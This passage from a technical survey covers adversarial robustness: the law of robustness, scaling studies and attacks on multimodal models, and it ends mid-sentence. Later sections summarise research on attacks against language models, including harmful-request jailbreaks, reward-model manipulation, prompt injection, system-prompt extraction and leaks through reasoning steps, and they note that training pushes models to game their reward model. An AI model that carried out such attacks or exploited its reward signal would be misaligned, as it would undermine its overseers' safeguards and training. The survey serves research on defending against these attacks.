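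For larger images, the formula predicts nearly the same thing as the linearity explanation. CIFAR-10 data already leave 93% of input directions unoccupied, so that share can hardly grow, and the gradient stays about the same length.

Work on perceptual manifolds gives even less reason to expect ordinary training to improve robustness. Fort and colleagues found that wider networks and larger training sets raised the dimension of the accepted sets, and CLIP's manifolds fill most of the available dimensions despite its huge training set. If high dimension causes vulnerability, larger models trained in the usual way should remain vulnerable. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires training that lowers the manifolds' dimension towards that of natural images. Even the best networks they compared still have manifolds of higher dimension than natural images.

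## How many parameters a smooth fit requires

In most of the theories discussed so far, the number of parameters does not directly affect adversarial vulnerability. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness is an exception, because it states how many parameters a model needs to fit noisy training data smoothly.

The law concerns models that predict a number. Each input has d values, scaled so that a typical input has length 1, and each label lies between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known. No model can have a lower mean squared error on new data, so a model with a lower error on its training data must have fitted some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke proved that if a model with p parameters has a training error of at most σ² − ε on n examples, its Lipschitz constant is very likely to be at least of order

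(ε/σ) √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of labels in widely used datasets are wrong. If the labels are ±1 and 3.3% of them are flipped at random, σ² is about 0.13. A perfect fit has ε = σ², so the bound is 0.36 √(nd/p). For CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072, the bound is about 20 when p = n and 0.36 when p = nd. A smooth fit therefore needs about d times as many parameters as a fit that doesn't have to be smooth.

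Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the labels while being almost flat on average, so a large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that typical inputs have adversarial examples.

### Why fitting noise takes parameters

The proof relies on isoperimetry, the form of concentration in which every smooth function is nearly constant on typical inputs. Suppose the labels are coin flips and a single function f, with Lipschitz constant L, is fixed before the data are drawn.

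1. Isoperimetry keeps f(x) close to its average. For Gaussian inputs, the probability that it differs from the average by t or more is at most 2 exp(−dt²/2L²). With d = 3,072, L = 10 and t = 1, this is about 4 in 10 million.
2. To fit the labels, f must equal +1 on about half of the examples and −1 on the rest. Its average is at least 1 away from one of these values, so about n/2 examples each require an unlikely deviation.
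3. The examples are independent, so the probabilities multiply. The chance that f fits all the labels is of order exp(−nd/L²), leaving out constants in the exponent.
4. A model with p parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but those with nearly equal parameters are nearly identical. About e^p distinct functions remain, apart from a logarithmic factor in the exponent.
5. The chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least of order nd/L², so L must be at least of order √(nd/p).

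Real labels are partly predictable, so the full proof subtracts the predictable part. A model whose error is below the noise level must correlate with the remaining noise, and the same counting argument limits that correlation.

A small network distilled from a large one is still subject to the limit, because the small network's size determines the bound, apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the large one. Stopping training before the error falls below the noise level avoids the limit, because the model then never fits the noise.

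### Why the data must be a mixture

Isoperimetry cannot hold for a whole dataset with distinct classes, such as cats and dogs. If it did, every smooth function would take nearly the same value on both, so none could tell them apart. Bubeck and Sellke therefore allow a mixture of distributions, each of which satisfies isoperimetry. A smooth function can then have one average value for cats and another for dogs, but it still varies little within each group. Changing a group's average value doesn't help fit the noise, because the noise within a group averages out to almost zero.

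That averaging takes many examples. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* works out explicit constants and, for k components and a failure probability of δ, requires

nε² ≥ 4,096 k log(16k/δ)

Even with ε at its maximum of 1 and δ = 1%, this comes to about 400,000 examples for 10 components and 58 million for 1,000. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 10 classes, and the usual ImageNet benchmark has 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. If each class is one component, the theorem as proved doesn't cover either benchmark, though better constants might reduce these requirements.

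### The threshold for ImageNet

If we ignore constants, a Lipschitz constant of order 1 requires p to be of order nd. The result for ImageNet depends mainly on which dimension d stands for. The table also includes the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images, the number Bubeck and Sellke use.

| Meaning of d | d | nd for 1.28 million images | nd for 14 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
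| Pixel values | 150,528 | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 2.1 × 10¹² |
| About a hundredth of the pixel values | 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁹ | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Intrinsic dimension, higher estimate | 40 | 5.1 × 10⁷ | 5.6 × 10⁸ |
| Intrinsic dimension, lower estimate | 20 | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁸ |

Bubeck and Sellke guess that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values, which gives a threshold of 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The robust ImageNet networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹, so they suggest that good robust models might not exist yet because networks are too small. They call this discussion highly speculative. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's intrinsic dimension, which would put the threshold within the size range of networks that already existed.

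An intrinsic dimension of 20 or 40 may be too low for this purpose. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a d-dimensional surface of radius r behaves as if its dimension were d/r². If the images of one class vary along 20 directions but spread only a tenth as far as the whole dataset, the effective dimension is 2,000, and a smooth fit to the usual benchmark would need 2.6 billion parameters.

MNIST allows a rough check. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, nd is between about 1 million and 10 million. This range includes the 3 million figure, while the classical rule of one parameter per example gives only 60,000. However, the experiments measured accuracy on new images under an l∞ attack, while the law concerns training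 error and l2 distances, and the range for d is wide enough to fit many results.

The explicit constants in *Four Extensions* show how far p = nd is from a proven threshold. Its bound is

(ε/512) √(nd/Q)

for standard Gaussian data, where Q is p times a logarithm, plus a small term. Even if the labels are pure noise, the fit is perfect and d is the number of pixel values, this exceeds 1 on ImageNet only for networks with fewer than about 735,000 parameters. The paper also proves that a model almost certainly cannot fit below the noise level unless Q exceeds nε²/1,024. For models that can, the bound is therefore never above √d/16, which is 24 for d = 150,528 and only 0.28 for d = 20. Any function that outputs +1 and −1 on two inputs of length 1 already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, so with d = 20 the explicit bound adds nothing. The law is more reliable as a rule for how the requirement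 scales than as an estimate of the size a particular model needs.

### Large weights, heavier tails and dependent data

Step 4 of the proof works only if the weights are not too large, since otherwise a tiny change in a parameter could produce a very different function. Bubeck and Sellke showed that the law can fail without this condition. They built a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter that fits at least three quarters of n random labels, where n can grow exponentially with d. Its Lipschitz constant is of order d^(3/2), far below the √(nd) the law would require. The network uses a contrived activation function, and they left open whether ReLU networks allow a similar construction.

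For two-layer ReLU networks, the bound doesn't require a limit on the weights. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that a two-layer network with m neurons that fits n noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m), however large its weights. Such a network has about md parameters, so this matches √(nd/p). Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and every other piecewise-linear activation, assuming the inputs are Gaussian or uniformly distributed on a sphere.

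The proof counts functions instead of parameter settings. Each ReLU neuron bends the function along a flat surface, and bends along different surfaces cannot cancel. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most 2L at a bend, so the size of each bend is limited even if the weights are huge. Shmalo also shows that 2n neurons are enough for a smooth fit when the examples are well separated, so the requirement is roughly one neuron per example. The conjecture remains open for smooth activations in general, and nobody has removed the logarithmic factor.

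*Four Extensions* relaxes other assumptions:

| What the data or model may be | Effect on the bound | Extra limit on model size |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with heavier tails than a Gaussian | Same rate | Q at most 61n |
| A mixture of components that are concentrated to different degrees | Depends on the average component, not the worst | None |
| A model with K outputs | Weaker by at most √K | None |
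| Examples that each depend on the one before | Same rate | Q at most about n/2,700 |

When d is large, the threshold p = nd lies far beyond the limits on Q. So for heavier tails and dependent examples, the theorems rule out smooth fits by fairly small models but don't prove that a smooth fit requires nd parameters. *Four Extensions* also proves that some limit of this kind is unavoidable for heavier tails.

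### Data without isoperimetry

Wu and colleagues drop the isoperimetry assumption. For any distribution inside a ball of radius 1, they prove a bound of order ε√(n/p), which lacks the factor √d. They present this as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for networks with moderate weights, but their bound is weaker than the conjectured one by a factor of √d because it is in terms of the number of parameters rather than the number of neurons.

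They infer that p of order n may be enough for a smooth fit, and cite models with 10⁶ parameters that robustly fit CIFAR-10 and models with 10⁷ to 10⁸ that robustly fit ImageNet. These figures agree equally well with the original law if d is the intrinsic dimension and equals 20, because nd is then 10⁶ for CIFAR-10 and 2.6 × 10⁷ for ImageNet. A weaker lower bound also cannot show that fewer parameters suffice than the original law requires, and on isoperimetric data they do not.

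Another of their theorems shows that, even with unlimited parameters, a model that fits below the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order εn^(1/d). As the number of examples grows, neighbouring inputs come closer together, and noise gives some of them conflicting labels that only a steep function can fit. The bound grows very slowly in high dimension. Doubling it takes 2^d times as many examples, which is about a million times for d = 20.

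Wu and colleagues suggest that developers with very large datasets could train on less data or add input dimensions to spread the examples out. Under the linearity explanation, however, extra dimensions could help an attacker who is allowed to change every input value by a fixed amount. The theories disagree because the first is about room to fit the training examples and the second is about the attacker's freedom to change an input.

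### A version for classifiers

The Lipschitz constant of a classifier's scores says little about its robustness, since multiplying every score by 10 makes the constant ten times as large without changing any label. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, instead measure stability, which is the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. They consider a set of about e^p classifiers and let R be the lowest error rate that any of them has on new data. If one of them has a training error of at most R − ε, its stability is very likely to be at most of order

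√(p/nd) / ε

or of order 1/√d, whichever is larger, leaving out a logarithm. An average distance of order 1 again requires p of order nd. For networks with continuously adjustable weights, they prove a similar result about the gap between the scores divided by the Lipschitz constant.

On a single isoperimetric distribution, concentration of measure already limits stability to order 1/√d, unless the classifier gives nearly all inputs the same label. The law is therefore more informative for mixtures, where a classifier can be stable on well-separated classes until it must also fit wrong labels. Von Berg and colleagues state that their framework extends to mixtures.

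They also measured how stability changes with width. They trained fully connected networks with 4 or 8 hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks with widths up to 1,024 on CIFAR-10. Every network in the comparison reached at least 99% training accuracy. They then used several l2 attacks to search for the smallest change to each test image that altered its predicted label.

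Stability generally rose with width and then levelled off, along with test accuracy. But in the 8-layer MNIST networks, stability at first fell with width. The narrow networks had needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99%, compared with two for the widest, and longer training increases the distance to the boundary. When all of them trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout.

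The isoperimetry condition on the data also seemed to matter. On artificial Gaussian data with small variance, stability rose with network width and then levelled off. With a larger variance, which weakens the condition, stability fluctuated as width increased and fell for the widest networks.

These results agree with the direction of the law but hardly test its formula. The theorem limits how stable a network can be but doesn't imply that a wider network will be more stable. The experiments did not vary the number of examples or wrong labels. The widest 8-layer CIFAR-10 network has about 36 million parameters, roughly a quarter of nd if d counts pixel values, so stability levelled off well before that threshold. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the networks were approaching the stability of the best classifier of their kind. Attacks also failed more often on the largest networks, so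 some of the measured gain could come from weaker attacks.

### Enough parameters do not guarantee robustness

Bubeck and Sellke give a function that reaches the threshold. It places a smooth bump of height yᵢ at each training input xᵢ, and each bump falls to zero at a distance of 1. Random inputs of length 1 in high dimension are typically about 1.4 apart, so each bump is zero at the other training inputs. The function has n(d + 1) parameters, fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant of order 1. But a new random input is also about 1.4 from every training input, so the function outputs zero there and doesn't generalize.

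*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) examines how fitting noise affects robustness on new data. An attacker may move each input by up to ρ, and the paper measures the largest squared error this can cause. For a model with Lipschitz constant L that fits the training labels perfectly, this error is at most L²ρ² on the training data but at least the noise variance σ² on new data. With σ² = 0.13, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, it is at most 0.01 on the training data and at least 0.13 on new data. A small Lipschitz constant therefore keeps the model close to its training labels under attack, including the wrong ones, but cannot remove the error that noise causes on new data.

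Whether a given number of parameters is enough for robustness can depend on the architecture. *Four Extensions* summarises results by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on random features models, in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training changes only the output layer. By their measure of sensitivity, these models remain non-robust at every size. Another simplified model, which treats a very wide network as linear in its weights, does become robust once p reaches the order of nd, provided that its neurons respond equally to positive and negative inputs.

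Wu and colleagues proved that robustness on new data can also require exponentially more examples than robustness on the training set. For d = 20, there is a distribution on which any method that produces functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 requires more than about 5 × 10¹¹ examples to get its expected error less than 0.25 above the noise level.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved a similar result for the number of parameters. A ReLU network of moderate size can be robust on its training data, but for some well-separated classes only a network of size exponential in d can be robust on new data. This holds even for some classes that a flat boundary can separate. The network has to be this large because exponentially many well-separated points fit into d dimensions, and it must be able to label them in a correspondingly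 huge number of ways. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the required size is exponential in k instead.

These exponential bounds apply to the hardest distributions, and nobody has shown that photographs are among them. Tanay and Griffin's images, in which the right half is either black or white, also have 10,000 dimensions, but a linear classifier classifies them robustly.

### Whether language models fit noisy labels

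Von Berg and colleagues suggest that their law may help explain why large language models generalise well, because these models have enough capacity to bring their training loss close to zero. They did not test this. The law applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level, which capacity alone does not guarantee.

For a language model, the label is the next token, and the noise is the part of it that can't be predicted from the preceding text. In a single pass through the data, the model predicts each passage before training on it, so the training loss is measured on new text and on average cannot fall below the noise level. The finished model might still have memorised the noise in passages it has seen, but its size limits how much it can store.

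Llama 3 8B has about 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, or 128 billion bits in total, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If each token contains just one bit of unpredictable information, the training text contains 15 trillion bits of noise. The model could store less than 1% of that noise, even if it used every parameter for nothing else. Initial training on this scale cannot come close to the perfect fit that von Berg and colleagues describe, so the law gives little reason to expect a large Lipschitz constant.

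The law is more relevant to passages that occur many times in the training text and to later training that repeats a small dataset. If the same model makes many passes over 10,000 examples, it may well fit their noise. Its 8 billion parameters exceed nd for any d below 800,000, so the law would allow a smooth fit, but training might still find a steep one.

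## What happened as models, data and compute grew

Researchers have measured whether larger models are more robust in practice. Most experiments increase the model size, dataset size or training compute (the number of calculations used in training) while keeping the attack fixed. A few also give the attacker more compute.

### Image classifiers without adversarial training

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 image classifiers with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It tested them on six kinds of altered picture, including random shifts in colour and brightness, patterned masks laid over the image, corruptions such as noise and blur, and artistic renditions of the same objects. The average attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase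 in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

These changes are plainly visible, have no perturbation budget and don't depend on the model under attack, so they are not worst-case perturbations. A model can handle them well and still fail against tiny deliberate changes. CLIP models, for example, train on hundreds of millions of images or more. Yet Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues could fool an undefended CLIP-based classifier on 90% of their 64 by 64 seed photographs by changing each pixel value by about a third of a grey level.

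The flat-boundary formula that Ford and colleagues tested may explain why improving robustness to noise improves adversarial robustness so little. By that formula, cutting a model's error rate under Gaussian noise from 10% to 1% increases the distance to the nearest error by a factor of only 1.8.

The two trends also overlap, because developers tend to train larger models on more images. Among the 36 models, the correlation between the logarithms of model size and dataset size is 0.59. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore fitted both at once:

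attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters)

At a fixed model size, ten times as many images lower the success rate by only 0.46 points. The two fits together imply that models with ten times the data also had about 1.6 times the parameters, which accounts for 2.7 of the original 3.2 points. The estimate for parameters falls only slightly, from 13.4 to 12.5.

The separated figures are still correlations among models that also differ in architecture, training method and image quality. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an average attack success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two SigLIP models came close, but their dataset was about 155 times as large.

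Training on the right kind of image change can matter more than model size. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, one of the smallest models in the study, on images with masks. The fine-tuned model came roughly as close to human accuracy on masked images as a DINOv2 model with more than three times as many parameters. The improvement carried over to masks of other shapes but not to masks in new colours.

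### Image classifiers with adversarial training

Scale clearly improves robustness when the network trains on worst-case perturbations. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured the gain on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), using the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they generated the rest with other neural networks, at seven levels of quality. With few exceptions, each training run used every image only once.

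They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. Higher-quality generated images lower both B and E, so data quality affects this remaining loss as well as how quickly the loss approaches it.

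Compute is proportional to N × D, so with fixed compute, a larger network has to train on fewer images. According to the formula, if the images are good, both numbers should grow at nearly the same rate. With 100 times the compute, the network should have about 9 times as many parameters and train on about 11 times as many images. Earlier record holders were too large for their datasets. A network of 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute as the previous record holder, reached a robust accuracy of 71.6%, about one percentage point higher than the older network, which had 267 million parameters.

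The largest network, trained on 500 million samples, set a record of 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and reached 93.7% without an attack. Mądry and colleagues had reached 46% in 2017, though against PGD alone. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for the largest network. Accuracy would therefore rise by an average of less than two percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 25,000 of the best chips of the time would need about 3,000 years to do that many calculations.

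The formula predicted the results of runs left out of the fit, which is good evidence for it over the range tested. The plateau is much less certain, because it is an extrapolation across nearly nine orders of magnitude. The extrapolation also assumes the same family of networks and training method throughout.

RobustBench still has similar records. Bunzel listed the leaders in July 2026, when the newest entry dated from 2024:

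| Test | Budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l∞ 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (the same kind of image in 100 classes) | l∞ 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet | l∞ 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a method that modifies an adversarially trained network after training. The leader in the first row has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, so scale probably explains little of its 1.6-point advantage over that network.

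The ImageNet results may understate the benefit of larger datasets, because 29 of the 30 networks on that list used no additional training images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports that adversarially training a very large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion web images, substantially raised the ImageNet records of its time.

### Attacked images that people also misread

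A robust accuracy of 100% may be the wrong goal for CIFAR-10, because some attacked images no longer show their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, tried to classify the attacked versions.

The three people correctly identified about 64% of the attacked images, and their accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have recognised every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau.

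The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people and the network chose the same wrong class. In the others, no object was clearly visible.

| | All 10,000 attacked images | The 9,273 valid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.7% | 79.5% |
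| People (estimated) | 90.5% | 96.5% |

Invalid images therefore account for about 28% of the network's failures. The network also misclassified 1,902 images whose class people could recognise. The study is small, the participants knew what the research was about, and some images were hard to recognise even before the attack. The close match between human accuracy and the plateau could also be a coincidence, since each figure depends on an untested assumption.

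RobustBench counts the invalid images as failures because it uses the corrupted-instance definition. Under the error-region definition, a network that labels an altered image "deer" is correct if the image now looks like a deer.

The result also implies that classes come much closer together than the sampled photographs suggest. Yang and colleagues found that every CIFAR-10 test image differs from every training image of another class by at least 56 grey levels in some pixel value. Yet changing pixel values by 8 grey levels can make people see some images as a different class.

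These images come from attacks on a highly robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks did. Invisible changes can defeat an ordinary classifier, but they usually leave people in no doubt about the image's class.

### Text models without adversarial training

Text allows a cleaner test of model size, because some developers release families of models trained in the same way. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Pythia models, all trained on the same set of about 300 billion tokens, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the models for binary classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the text, and the researchers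 checked that this did not change the correct answer. They counted only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

Larger Pythia models were often more robust, but not on every task:

| Task | Accuracy without attack, smallest and largest Pythia | Effect of size on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 86.1%, 95.5% | Falls from almost 100% to below 20% |
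| Is an email spam? | 98.0%, 99.0% | Higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million |
| Which of two words is longer? | 87.6%, 96.0% | None |

Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on judging which of two conversations is less harmful, but not on spam. Robustness generally varied less with size than it did for Pythia.

Robustness rose steadily with size when Howe and colleagues attacked versions of Qwen2.5 trained to follow instructions. They measured how often the models answered harmful requests that the models had previously refused. Unlike the classifiers, these models had already undergone safety training. Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from this training, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of size.

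Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that larger reward models, which score a language model's answers to guide its training, were not reliably more robust. They attacked three versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The developers had trained all three on 26 million comparisons between answers, apparently without adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to attack. As the models grew, inserting an irrelevant sentence into a good answer more often raised its score, which it should not do.

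Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result shows that a larger and more accurate reward model is not always harder to fool. This matters because training rewards the language model for any answer that scores highly, good or not, so the language model in effect attacks the reward model.

### Text models with adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacked examples, adding 200 new ones in each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round takes more compute for a larger model, and they used more compute in total.

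Large and small models benefited in about the same proportion. A large model that started out more robust kept its lead but did not extend it.

Size helped more when the attack differed from those in training. The models had trained on strings placed at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues moved the string to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust. However, training on random strings gave small models some protection against a much stronger attack but helped large models less.

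Tamber and colleagues found that models trained to resist changes to individual words were often no better at resisting inserted sentences, and vice versa. The researchers therefore combined several kinds of adversarial training. The table shows the results for a reward model with 3 billion parameters.

| Attack success rate | Ordinary training | Combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled, repeated or reordered words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
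| Token swaps chosen with the model's gradient | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible word swaps | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| An inserted irrelevant sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The training also made successful attacks slower. Plausible word swaps, for instance, took an average of 83 edits instead of 49, but they still succeeded almost every time given enough attempts.

These improvements reduced accuracy only slightly. The reward model's average score on two benchmarks fell from 63.3% to 62.9%, and the same approach slightly improved the search models in the study. Howe and colleagues found that accuracy on normal text usually stayed the same or rose. In image classification, by contrast, even the most robust CIFAR-10 network is about six percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary one.

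### Attackers with more compute

Weak attacks exaggerate the robustness of text models too. When Tamber and colleagues limited an attack to about a sixteenth as many candidate edits in one test, adversarial training seemed to reduce its success rate far more than it reduced the full attack's.

Howe and colleagues found that attack success rates rose smoothly as the attacker used more compute, whether or not the model had been adversarially trained. Larger Pythia models took more steps to attack, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Each step also takes more compute against a larger model, because the attacker has to run the model to test each change.

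To compare the two sides, they calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against spam classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training. Over the range they tested, the relation was roughly

attack compute ∝ (defence compute)^s

with s below 1 for every Pythia model. When the defender doubles its spending, the attacker can keep the same success rate by spending less than twice as much. For illustration, if s were 0.5, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. The exponent was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

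At the same level of defence compute, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. None of their models reached that point, and the comparison covers only one defence, which could be made more efficient.

Equal amounts of compute also place different burdens on the defender and the attacker. The defender runs adversarial training once, and it protects the model on every later input. The attacker needs compute for each input but may need only one success. A low attack success rate may therefore be acceptable for a spam filter but not for a system where a single failure is serious.

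Image attacks seem to gain less from extra compute than text attacks do. Bartoldson and colleagues note that 40 steps of PGD usually give a robust accuracy only about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack, which uses much more compute. One likely reason is that pixel values can change gradually, so following the gradient quickly produces a nearly optimal attack. Tokens are discrete, which makes the gradient a less reliable guide, so a longer search helps more. Stronger image attacks may still exist.

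### More time to reason

A defender can also use more compute when the model answers, rather than when it trains. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, and developers can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini without adversarial training for the tasks. More reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks. In many cases the attack success rate approached zero, although extra reasoning didn't help in some important cases.

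*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found a similar benefit in openly available models, most notably against attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads and attacks that try to make it reveal its confidential instructions. But when the evaluation also counted the intermediate steps, robustness fell consistently as the models reasoned for longer.

A calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose each token of reasoning has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing something the model should withhold. The chance of at least one leak is then 9.5% for 1,000 tokens and 63% for 10,000, even if the model removes the material from its final answer every time. Real tokens are not independent, so the figures are only illustrative.

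Whether longer reasoning improves security depends on what an attacker can see or influence. If only the final answer matters, the extra steps give the model more chances to detect an attack. If users can read the steps, or if the model takes actions during them, each step is another chance for failure. Reasoning also adds compute to every answer, including answers to harmless requests, whereas adversarial training adds it only once, during training.

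### How the results compare with the predictions

| Result | Theory that predicted it | Theory that has difficulty with it |
|---|---|---|
| Without adversarial training, larger text models are not reliably more robust | Linearity; non-robust features | Superposition, if larger models store no more features |
| With adversarial training, more images improve robustness | Non-robust features | Worst-case bounds on how much data robustness requires |
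| The most accurate image classifiers are not the most robust | Non-robust features | Concentration of measure as the main cause |
| Robust accuracy rises even when parameters and images grow together | None directly | The law of robustness as the main explanation |
| Adversarial training costs text models little accuracy | None | An unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness |

The Pythia models come close to a suitable test of the superposition explanation, because their width grows while their training text stays the same. If the number of stored features also stayed the same, larger models should have been more robust on every task. They were not, but nobody counted their features, and a larger model may learn more of them from the same text. The linearity explanation, in which model size has no direct effect, fits these results more easily.

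The film-review results fit the concentration theorems well, because the models became more robust as they made fewer errors. In the word-length task, accuracy rose by about as much but robustness didn't improve. The theorems only set an upper limit on robustness, so this result is consistent with them, but it shows that something else kept the models well below the limit. CIFAR-10 gives stronger evidence that other factors matter. The best ordinary networks make errors on 0.5% of normal images and the most robust network on 6.4%, so the most robust network's robustness clearly doesn't come from a low error rate.

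In the law of robustness, the minimum Lipschitz constant depends on the ratio of training examples to parameters. This ratio hardly changes as compute grows in the best training plans of Bartoldson and colleagues, so the minimum hardly changes either, yet robust accuracy still improved. Most of these networks also saw each image only once, which gave them little opportunity to fit the noise that the law is about. More parameters evidently help for some other reason, perhaps because a robust classifier is a more complicated function to learn, as Goodfellow and colleagues and Mądry and colleagues suspected.

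More images helped, as Ilyas and colleagues predicted for adversarial training, but the size of the benefit is harder to reconcile with the worst-case bounds. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculated that the regions around the training images cover almost none of the space where a robust classifier must be right. A network that resists attacks on three quarters of new images must therefore be extrapolating successfully between those regions. This implies that photographs are much easier to classify robustly than the hardest distributions in the proofs.

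Input dimension is a poor predictor of the best robust accuracy achieved by adversarially trained networks. ImageNet images have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-100 images and ten times as many classes, but the leading ImageNet network's robust accuracy is 17 points higher than that of the leading CIFAR-100 network. Attacks on the ImageNet network may change each value only half as much, but because there are more values, the total l2 change can still be about 3.5 times as large. Differences in the data and networks could partly explain the higher accuracy. The comparison is consistent with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that adversarial training can largely remove the √d growth in vulnerability.

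None of the theories accounts for how long a model reasons, because they treat a model as a fixed function from input to output. A model that reasons for longer computes a different function with the same parameters. The o1-preview and o1-mini results therefore show that robustness can change substantially while input dimension, hidden width, parameter count and training data stay the same.

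## What images and audio add to language models

An attacker can change only the words given to a text-only model. A multimodal model also accepts images or sound, to which the attacker can make tiny changes like those made to the panda photograph.

A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the vector at each position in the text can be one of only 50,000.

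*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a separate encoder turns each kind of input into vectors and the model combines them with those of the text. LLaVA, an openly available model, uses the image encoder from CLIP. The encoder divides a 336 by 336 pixel image into 576 patches and produces a vector for each one. A small component called the projector converts these vectors to the language model's width, and the language model then processes them much like the vectors of 576 text tokens. Unlike the vectors of text tokens, they need not match any entry in the vocabulary, and they vary continuously with the pixels.

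Images are easier to attack than text in two ways. A pixel can change by a single grey level, whereas replacing a token usually produces a visibly different word. An attacker also needs less searching to find a change that works when the values are continuous. Fort tried both kinds of attack on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Attacking continuous vectors took 300 gradient steps, while replacing eight tokens meant trying all of the roughly 50,000 possibilities at each position, about 400,000 in total.

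### Counting bits

Fort hypothesizes that an attacker's control depends on how many input bits they can set compared with how many bits specify the output. Choosing one of 1,000 image classes takes only 10 bits, while a 224 by 224 colour image contains 1.2 million. With so many more possible inputs than outputs, Fort argues, regions belonging to different classes lie next to each other almost everywhere, so a wrong answer is always close by. Researchers can test this idea on language models because they can make the output as long as they like.

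Suppose an attacker controls one vector of d numbers, each stored in p bits. If it takes χ input bits to control one output bit, and the vocabulary has V tokens, the number of output tokens they can dictate is

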